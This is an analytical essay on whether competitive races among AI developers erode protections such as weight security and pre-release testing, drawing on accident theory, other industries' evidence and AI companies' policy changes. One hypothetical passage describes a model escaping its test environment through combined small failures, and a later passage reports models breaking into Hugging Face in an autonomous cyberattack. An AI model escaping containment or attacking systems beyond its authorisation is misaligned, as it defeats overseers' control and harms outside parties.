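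This is the strongest objection to the second premise, that a race lowers spending or care on protections. The theory doesn't predict whether a race will strengthen or weaken the protection of weights. Much depends on how far a measure slows the company down. Encrypting stored weights may cause little delay, but making researchers ask permission each time they use the weights could slow every experiment. Only the companies' record can show whether they have tightened security as competition has grown.

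The objection assumes that the thieves stay the same, as they do in Gordon and Loeb's model. But a race also makes a model more valuable to thieves, so it may attract more capable ones. Suppose that a race attracts thieves who would succeed 80% of the time without extra security, and that it raises both the price of security and the developer's loss from a theft to 2.5 times their original levels. The developer would increase its security work from $100 million to about $183 million, but the chance of theft would still rise from 20% to 28%.

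Attackers may also respond to the defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. As the defender invests more, the attacker has more to gain from tools that wear down those defences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes how defences can instead deter attackers, who may not bother looking for a flaw if the defender is likely to find it first or repair it soon after a break-in. Fast repair is a weaker deterrent to someone stealing weights, who needs the flaw only long enough to copy them.

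Two of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions fit AI developers badly. First, their model excludes catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin would spend more than their rule suggests. The prospect of ruin might make a developer more careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, even if other people lose far more. Second, they assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts. Bengio and colleagues report that closing the gaps in the security of model weights would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. If most of these have to be in place before they stop a capable attacker, a company that can't afford all of them may buy none.

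### Which protections lose out

Many protections give a developer little private benefit to offset the delay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives for AI safety can resemble those in information security. The table applies the reasoning about theft to other protections.

| Protection | Who loses most if it fails | What a race does to the developer's incentive |
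|---|---|---|
| Guarding the newest weights and research secrets | The developer if a rival gets them, outsiders if someone uses them to cause harm | Raises both the cost and the private benefit |
| Guarding older weights | Mainly outsiders | Raises the cost, and lowers the private benefit as newer models replace them |
| Blocking help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mainly outsiders | Mostly raises the cost |
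| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Mainly outsiders | Mostly raises the cost, since tests can hold up a launch |
| Isolating tests from the internet | Outsiders if a model attacks them, the developer if an intruder gets in | Mostly raises the cost of containing the model |
| Monitoring models used within the company | Both | Raises the private benefit only for faults that damage the company's own work |

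The two interests can diverge widely over older weights. Suppose a newer model has reduced the developer's loss from theft of the old one to $250 million, while security costs the same as before. In the example, the developer then does best by spending nothing extra on security, which leaves a 40% chance of theft. The old model could still be just as useful to a criminal. In practice, the same locks and networks often protect both old and new weights, so the older ones may benefit from security bought for the newest.

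Even when an attacker steals the newest weights, the developer's loss depends on who the attacker is. A competitor could use the model to win customers, but a terrorist group would not compete for them. A developer worried mainly about competitors might therefore focus on preventing industrial espionage and pay less attention to other thieves. Most defences work against both, though, because a company seldom knows in advance who will attack it.

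Lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the developer, as the American rules on disputed withdrawals did for banks. But these costs often arrive late, and only if someone can trace the harm to the developer. The cost of missing a launch date is immediate and much easier to measure.

### Cuts that nobody decides to make

In the examples so far, someone works out a budget. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes a similar model of misconduct, the "amoral calculator", in which managers knowingly break rules when the gains exceed the likely penalties. She accepts that this sometimes happens, as when Ford's executives compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with the value they put on the lives a redesign would save. But she also cites a review of 17 cases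 of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits.

Protections can also weaken gradually through ordinary work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries: the company must not go broke, the workload must not become unbearable, and the work must remain safe. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small changes and tend to keep those that save time or money.

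Access to model weights at an AI developer could gradually widen. For example, an engineer needs access to fix a fault before a launch, and a manager grants it. Removing it afterwards takes effort, and the engineer may need it again, so the manager leaves it in place. After a year of similar requests, far more people can copy the weights than anyone intended. A race would speed this up, because urgent requests would come more often and fewer people would have time to review old permissions.

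Extra layers of defence can hide the drift. Rasmussen points out that when a system has several protections, breaking one usually has no visible effect. The access list can grow without any theft because the company also limits how much data can leave its network. Another team may then relax that limit to speed up its own transfers, assuming that only a few people can reach the weights. Each team's choice is safe only if the other team hasn't also weakened its protection.

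Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that suited their own work, and none of them could easily see the combined danger. He attributes this accident and several others, including Chernobyl, to competitive pressure to cut costs. That explanation fits Chernobyl less well, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the state-run reactor as an example of a disaster without competitive pressure.

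### How warning signs become normal

Vaughan's best-known work concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals in the booster rockets. It was 36°F at launch. Vaughan studied NASA's records from 1977 onwards and concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they had broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule.

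She calls what went wrong the "normalisation of deviance". When boosters came back damaged, engineers treated the damage as an increased risk, found a cause that seemed specific to that flight, made a repair, and then classified the remaining risk as acceptable. Most flights had no such damage, so the next incident also looked isolated. Over the years, engineers and managers came to accept evidence that would have alarmed an outsider seeing it all at once.

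Production pressure still influenced which options seemed reasonable before anyone consciously compared safety with speed. NASA had persuaded Congress to fund the shuttle partly by promising frequent flights that would earn money. Vaughan found that concern about cost and schedule discouraged the team from stopping flights for the long time that further tests would take.

Safety reviews of AI models could change in the same way. Suppose a developer normally allows four weeks for a review, then allows three for an urgent release. Nothing goes wrong, so three weeks becomes the usual period. During the next review, a model behaves strangely in one test. The team finds a faulty setting, corrects it and approves the model. If a different oddity appears in each review, the team may never ask whether the oddities have a common cause, even if it follows the company's written procedure throughout,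 especially if finding out would take another month.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had to compete for money and show that it could fly often, even though the space race with the Soviet Union had largely ended. Vaughan's account of this pressure suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues are only partly right to present Challenger as an accident that happened without competitive pressure. An AI developer without close rivals could face similar pressure from investors, so ending an AI race would not necessarily end the pressure to hurry.

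### Small failures that combine

Some accidents would happen even without any pressure. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, summarises a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before people can understand and stop it. In such a system, several small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. Three Mile Island involved four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled had it happened on its own.

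A test of an AI model might fail similarly. The developer cuts the test off from the internet but lets it download software from one internal server. That server has a security flaw, the alarm for unusual traffic is off for maintenance, and the model is running without its usual refusals so the team can measure its full abilities. None of these would be serious alone, but together they could let the model escape the test environment.

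The purest cases of Perrow's "system accidents" involve neither production pressure nor a serious mistake by anyone. But pressure makes small failures more common, which can make combinations of them much more common. If each of four independent failures is present on 10% of days, all four coincide about once in 27 years. If haste doubles each rate to 20%, they coincide about once in 20 months. In practice they may coincide even more often, since the same rushed week could cause several of them.

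Perrow's theory therefore supports only a limited version of the claim about racing. A slower developer would still have accidents, and extra safeguards might not prevent them, because each safeguard adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But *Accidents, Normal* treats most accidents, including Challenger and Chernobyl, as results of avoidable mistakes. Haste can plausibly make such mistakes more likely in almost any organisation.

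*Accidents, Normal* also identifies a weakness in accident investigations that much of the evidence for drift shares. Investigators blame the conditions they find after a disaster, but rarely check how many similar plants had the same conditions and no disaster. Rasmussen and Vaughan explain convincingly how protections can decay, but a few famous accidents can't show how often such decay leads to harm. Comparisons of many firms in other industries are better suited to that question.

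### Whether good habits can withstand a race

Another group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. They call these high-reliability organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list four traits that these researchers consider important:

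- Leaders give priority to both safety and performance, and everyone agrees on those goals.
- Staff share a "culture of reliability", with some decisions made centrally and others by the people closest to the work.
- The organisation learns as much as it can from accidents and near misses.
- Backup equipment and repeated checks cover for individual failures.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar habits to AI developers, though they don't think these would be enough. A developer with these habits would investigate every unexplained permission to use the weights, let reviewers delay a launch, and treat any unexpected connection from a test machine as a near miss. If a company can keep such habits under pressure, a race won't necessarily make it careless.

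Dulac and colleagues doubt that the habits would transfer so easily. The organisations in the original studies used stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. They also had slack. Air traffic controllers keep planes far enough apart to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. The shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights despite unresolved problems.

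AI developers have more in common with the shuttle programme, because they don't fully understand their models and replace them often. A race also removes the spare time and resources that caution requires. If a developer expects to lose its lead by postponing a launch, telling staff that safety comes first won't resolve the conflict between safety and speed. Before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, its managers still described safety as the top priority, but the agency gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

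But Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism. They argue that engineers can often make a system safer by simplifying it and separating its parts rather than adding more safeguards. For a developer, this could mean keeping weights on fewer machines or running dangerous tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet. A missing cable is harder to overlook than an outdated permission, and someone would have to connect the computer deliberately.

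Rasmussen warns that people may use up an extra safety margin by working faster, so he prefers to make the limits of safe work visible. A developer could show managers how many people can copy the weights, or set a minimum review period that only a named executive can shorten. The executive could still shorten it under competitive pressure, but the company would have a record of who made the decision.

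## What other industries show about competition and safety

Economists have measured how competition affects safety or quality in several other industries, with mixed results. Scientists racing to publish did worse work, and garages with more competitors ran more lenient emissions tests. But US airlines and nuclear plants did not become measurably more dangerous when the government exposed them to competition.

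Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference:

- whether the prize goes to whoever finishes first
- whether customers can see safety, and want it
- whether the firm bears the loss when something fails
- whether an outside inspector enforces a minimum standard

### When finishing first matters

The closest parallel to an AI race is a race between research teams. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and want to be first to publish each one. The biologists deposit their structures in a public database that scores them on technical measures, such as how finely the experiment resolved the molecule, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of the work without relying on anyone's opinion.

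Their sample contains 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. They used facts known before each project began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Projects on promising proteins were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams (roughly 10% rather than 6%). Scientists finished these projects two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

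Promising proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups that try to map as many proteins as possible and write papers about only a fifth of them. Quality at these groups also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than at other groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

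The most direct comparison gives Hill and Stein's argument less support. Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same (0.018 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028). Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the races visible in the data are a noisy measure of that fear. To get around the noise, they use the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species, and they estimate large effects on both speed and quality.

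But noise of this kind should weaken both relationships by about the same proportion. The direct estimate is about a twelfth of the estimate from human proteins for speed, but only about a four-hundredth for quality, so noise alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps the teams that end up in races are better than average, or human proteins differ in some way unrelated to competition.

A survey experiment gives stronger evidence that competition speeds up research than that it lowers quality. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random half that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing. These scientists expected to finish in 11 months, while those who thought they had no rival expected to take 17. The scientists with a rival also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but their thoroughness score was only 3.4% lower. Scientists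 in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

The structural biologists hurried even though losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, according to an earlier study of the same races, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023). The study also found that losing teams received less attention.

### What customers see and want

Competition usually improves the things customers care about. This is a problem when customers want something that harms other people. In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions, and a driver whose car fails may have to pay for expensive repairs. If a garage passes a car that should fail, the driver is pleased and may come back for other work, but the car's excess emissions harm other people.

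*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and each extra competitor added to the effect up to about the sixth. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing their car. New garages, which had few regular customers and a high risk of closing, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

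A high pass rate doesn't prove fraud, since districts with many garages might also have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues address this by comparing two kinds of test. Mechanics can easily cheat on the tailpipe test for cars built before 1996, for example by testing a different car. Newer cars have a computer that records faults, which makes cheating harder. Competition raised leniency more for the older cars, as we would expect if garages were cheating. The state fixed the price of a test, so a garage could not attract customers by charging less. Competition might corrupt testing less where firms can compete on price.

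Software companies face nearly the opposite situation when someone finds a security flaw in their products, because customers want them to fix it. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that companies released a fix sooner when more of their rivals had the same flaw. The number of companies in unrelated markets that shared the flaw also affected how soon they released it. A likely reason is that the first company to publish a fix also alerts attackers to the flaw, which makes delay more dangerous for the others.

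*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined fixes for web browsers, which are free to users, over the decade from 2007. Companies patched faster when a few browsers held most of the market, although the benefit shrank when one company became too dominant. This is some of the best evidence that competition can improve security, but it concerns how quickly companies made repairs, not how secure their products were when released. A company could release careless software and still patch it quickly. The result also may not hold for all software.

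### Firms short of money

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). She adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over time. An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures rather than 3.42.

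This estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The relationship is stronger when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the relationship exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety. In that comparison, each extra percentage point of margin is associated with about 2.8% fewer accidents at the smaller airlines. At the largest airlines, the figure is 0.7% and could easily be due to chance. Rose suggests the relationship may be weaker there because large airlines can raise money more easily or because safety inspectors watch them more closely.

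Low profits don't always reflect competition, since fuel prices or a recession can also cause them. Peter Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as described by Brigham Young University (BYU), also suggests that poorer airlines are not always less safe. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that profits departed from the target in either direction.

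Rose's method looks for a steady rise or fall in accidents as profits change, so it could miss a pattern like Madsen's. If Madsen is right, the temptation to cut safety is greatest when a small saving could decide whether a company hits a target, though he doubts that managers consciously cut safety for this reason. Two AI developers a few weeks apart in a race might feel similar pressure, while one a year behind would gain much less by skipping a week of tests.

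### Deregulation with inspectors still in place

Until 1978, the US government limited price competition between airlines. In another paper, Rose found no increase in accident risk after the government removed these controls, although people had worried that the airlines' good safety record depended on them. From 1957 to 1986, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year.

Better aircraft could have hidden some harm from deregulation, and Rose's data leave out the small commuter airlines. Still, a large rise in accidents would probably have been visible. The government had let airlines compete on price, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to enforce safety rules. Airlines also had their own reasons to avoid crashes, including higher insurance premiums and the loss of passengers.

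Nuclear power offers a better comparison because only some plants became exposed to competition. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of US commercial reactors to companies that had to compete in the electricity market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The competing reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions. They also exposed workers to less radiation and produced more electricity.

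Hausman suggests that the owners became safer because outages were expensive. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so in a competitive market it earned large profits every day it ran. Utilities that could pass their costs on to customers had less reason to worry about a shutdown. She adds that this effect depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant.

The improvement itself is doubtful. Unsafe events are rare, so Hausman's estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated her analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. However, they did not find that competition made the plants less safe, which is what people had feared when the plants were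 sold.

None of this shows what competition did to the risk of a meltdown, which Hausman points out nobody can measure directly. An owner's incentives are also different for a meltdown, because the damage can far exceed everything the company owns. In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer argues that Tokyo Electric built the Fukushima plant on a coast that suffers massive earthquakes and tsunamis every century because the company would never have to pay the full cost of a disaster. His explanation rests heavily on one case, but it fits the security-spending model, in which a firm prevents only the losses it bears itself. A company that takes great care to avoid a week's outage could therefore still take too little care to avoid a catastrophe.

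### Where frontier AI fits

| Case | Prize for finishing first | What customers reward | Who bears the loss | Outside inspector | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes | Important results, published early | Mostly later researchers | None with much power | Faster work, probably of lower quality |
| Emissions tests | No | Leniency | The public | Weak | More lenient tests |
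| Software patches | Small | Quick fixes | Customers and the company | None | Faster fixes in one study, slower in another |
| Airlines after 1978 | No | Safety, when they can judge it | Airline and passengers | Strong | No measurable loss of safety |
| Nuclear plants | No | Cheap electricity | Owner for outages, the public for a meltdown | Strong | No measurable loss of safety |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Airlines and nuclear plants had strong inspectors, but their owners also lost money when things went wrong and got no reward for finishing first. Making quality visible does not seem to be enough by itself, since researchers rushed the protein structures even though anyone could look up their scores.

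Frontier developers probably gain something by being early, but Hill and Stein note that hurrying lowers quality only where quality comes from steady effort. That is true of pre-release testing, because a team with another month can try more ways to make the model misbehave. It is less true of guarding model weights, because a company can keep improving the same locks and networks between launches.

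Customers can't see how well a developer protects its model weights, but they do notice when a model refuses requests. In this respect the market partly resembles emissions testing, because some customers want a model that refuses less, much as drivers want a lenient test. Others, such as a bank using the same model to answer its customers, may prefer strict filters, so competition doesn't always favour fewer refusals. Garages also had to worry about more lenient competitors nearby. Similarly, players in the AI race experiment tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice.

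An AI developer's own losses vary even more with the type of failure. If its service stops working, it loses income immediately, as the owner of a nuclear plant does when the plant shuts down, so competition should make the service more reliable. If someone used a stolen model to cause a disaster, most of the loss would fall on other people, as it did at Fukushima.

The biggest difference between AI and the airline and nuclear industries is probably inspection. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their protections, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Nuclear inspectors know what to look for, and can count fires and unplanned shutdowns. There is much less agreement about which measurements would show that an AI developer is safe.

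Frontier AI differs from all of these industries in some ways. The plant owners Hausman studied made money by keeping the same reactors running smoothly for years, whereas AI developers make much of theirs by replacing one model with a better one, so careful operation is less often the profitable choice. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Later teams eventually corrected most of the rushed protein structures, at a typical cost of $120,000 each, but a developer cannot retrieve a stolen copy of a model.

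Averages can also hide the companies that matter most. New garages were the most lenient, and profits affected safety most at the smaller airlines. If a few AI developers are similarly careless, good security at the others may not help much, because a thief who wants a highly capable model can steal one from whichever company has the weakest security.

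## What AI companies have changed under competition

Some AI companies have rewritten their safety policies so that their promises depend on what rivals do, and insiders at OpenAI have described rushed safety tests. But companies have also tightened security and delayed their own models while competition was intense. All of this is evidence about the second premise, that a race leads companies to spend less on protections or take less care over them.

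The strongest evidence that competition leads AI companies to weaken protections is a company's own statement that it did so because of its rivals, although a company may find it easier to blame rivals than to admit it wanted more profit. Accounts from staff and outside testers are weaker evidence, because these people are often anonymous and may know only part of what the company does. Timing is weaker still, because a company that relaxes a rule during a fierce race and gives an unrelated reason may not have been responding to competition at all.

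### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a framework before, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If Anthropic couldn't get the protections ready in time, it would pause development and deployment.

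A footnote in the first version of the pledge, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to act.

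Holden Karnofsky led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy. In a post giving his own views, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily think the company had bound itself. The pledge to pause was therefore weaker than it looked, and by late 2024 it explicitly depended on what competitors did.

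### A narrower security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic changed which thieves it had to be able to stop to meet its ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard even if one of them could steal the model weights.

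Anthropic explained the change in its policy's changelog. It was concerned that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. But one employee who stole the weights and published them could give everyone an unguarded copy, so a small number of potential thieves is only partly reassuring.

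The change took effect on May 14, and Anthropic began applying ASL-3 protections to its models the same month. Perhaps the company narrowed the standard because the broader version would have delayed a launch, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Anthropic did not mention rivals, and a company without rivals might also have decided that defending against its own experts was too expensive.

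### Version 3.0 and its reasons

Anthropic was much more explicit about competition when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to add protections while the rest carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

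The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer implies that the company will pause whenever it can't keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic also moved some stronger protections into the recommendations, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which is roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

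Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting level of protection. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong protections and could lower them if competitors were lax. Under the new one, it promises weaker protections and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's policy change is the best evidence so far that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence about protections already in use, since Anthropic lowered only its promises for future models. The company also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had "not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

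In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on competition, slow government action and the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though those tests couldn't show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

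Some protections may also be beyond what any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the top security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company without rivals could wait until the protections existed. Anthropic thought it would lose its place at the frontier if it waited, so competition still mattered even where the immediate obstacle was technical.

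### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic would respond to its competitors' safety measures. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
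| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong protections | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

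The appendix contains no promise to delay if the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is roughly the situation that race models predict is most dangerous. The promise to delay when the developer has a clear lead also fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lead allows a developer to take more safety precautions.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. Any company is free to do this, and the clarification did not commit Anthropic to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still includes the appendix on competitors. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on a page updated on December 2.

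Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also say the old rules could backfire by giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so might trigger a costly pause. Their main worry about other companies is that those companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

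### Similar clauses at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

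In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind likewise wrote that some protections benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework from the same month makes a less direct allowance for competitors. It reserved the most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might fall outside that category if people could get the same help elsewhere.

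There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, they gain little when a second company offers the same help, and the second company loses customers by refusing. But one company after another can use this argument. One developer weakens its filters, a second follows because the extra harm seems small, and a third can then cite both. Each developer may be right that its own change adds little harm, yet together they have removed a protection that all three once had, and a criminal whom one company bans can move to the next.

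OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening. The clauses are companies' own statements about competition, like Anthropic's, but they show only what a company is prepared to do. If a company invoked one and then weakened a safeguard, that would be strong evidence that it was taking less care.

### Shorter tests and missing computing power

The best-known evidence that competition has already made AI companies less careful is an April 2025 *Financial Times* article on OpenAI. Citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, rather than the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure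 to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But some dangers take people a long time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them unless the new methods were much better at finding them.

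An earlier *Washington Post* story, from July 2024, reported that OpenAI had similarly squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that May. Both newspapers relied on insiders, and both stories are about OpenAI. They are good evidence that the company shortened its tests under pressure, but not of how common this was across the industry.

OpenAI also appears to have broken a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *Fortune* reported, again citing insiders, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving its 20%. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that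 safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

This is good evidence that the company prioritised other work over safety when it allocated resources. It is less clear that competition was the cause, because a company with no rivals might also prefer to spend its computing power on products it can sell.

More people have since spoken openly about competitive pressure. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from July 2026, describes it as a problem. A petition can show that a concern is widely shared, but not which tests a company shortened or how much it spent. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks of AI "more acute". He is well placed to know about the pressure, but he was also arguing for rules that would bind his competitors.

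### Security that competition improved

Competition has also led at least one company to strengthen its security. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had improperly copied OpenAI's models. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had since tightened its security. It restricted which employees could learn about sensitive projects, kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks, and put fingerprint locks on some rooms. It also blocked internet connections from its internal systems unless someone had specifically approved them.

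This fits the objection to the second premise, that fear of rivals can lead a company to guard its work better. The measures would also hinder a thief who wanted to cause harm. But they could do little to stop the kind of copying OpenAI had alleged, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, because anyone with an account can collect those answers without access to the weights.

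Anthropic has also strengthened its protections, though not obviously because of rivals. It says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which supports the idea that a demanding commitment can protect safety work from commercial pressure. It now plans to research defences against the world's best-resourced attackers and to keep central records of all critical development work for AI to search for signs of suspicious behaviour by people or models.

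According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its public goals in October 2026, almost three months before its deadline. It had promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that performed at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

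### Pauses that companies chose

Developers have also given up time before release. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei recalls that shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. Anthropic showed this restraint when there was much less competition.

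The pauses of 2026 are a better test, because competition was intense by then. OpenAI paused some training in August (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026) and reportedly moved resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capabilities. In September, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

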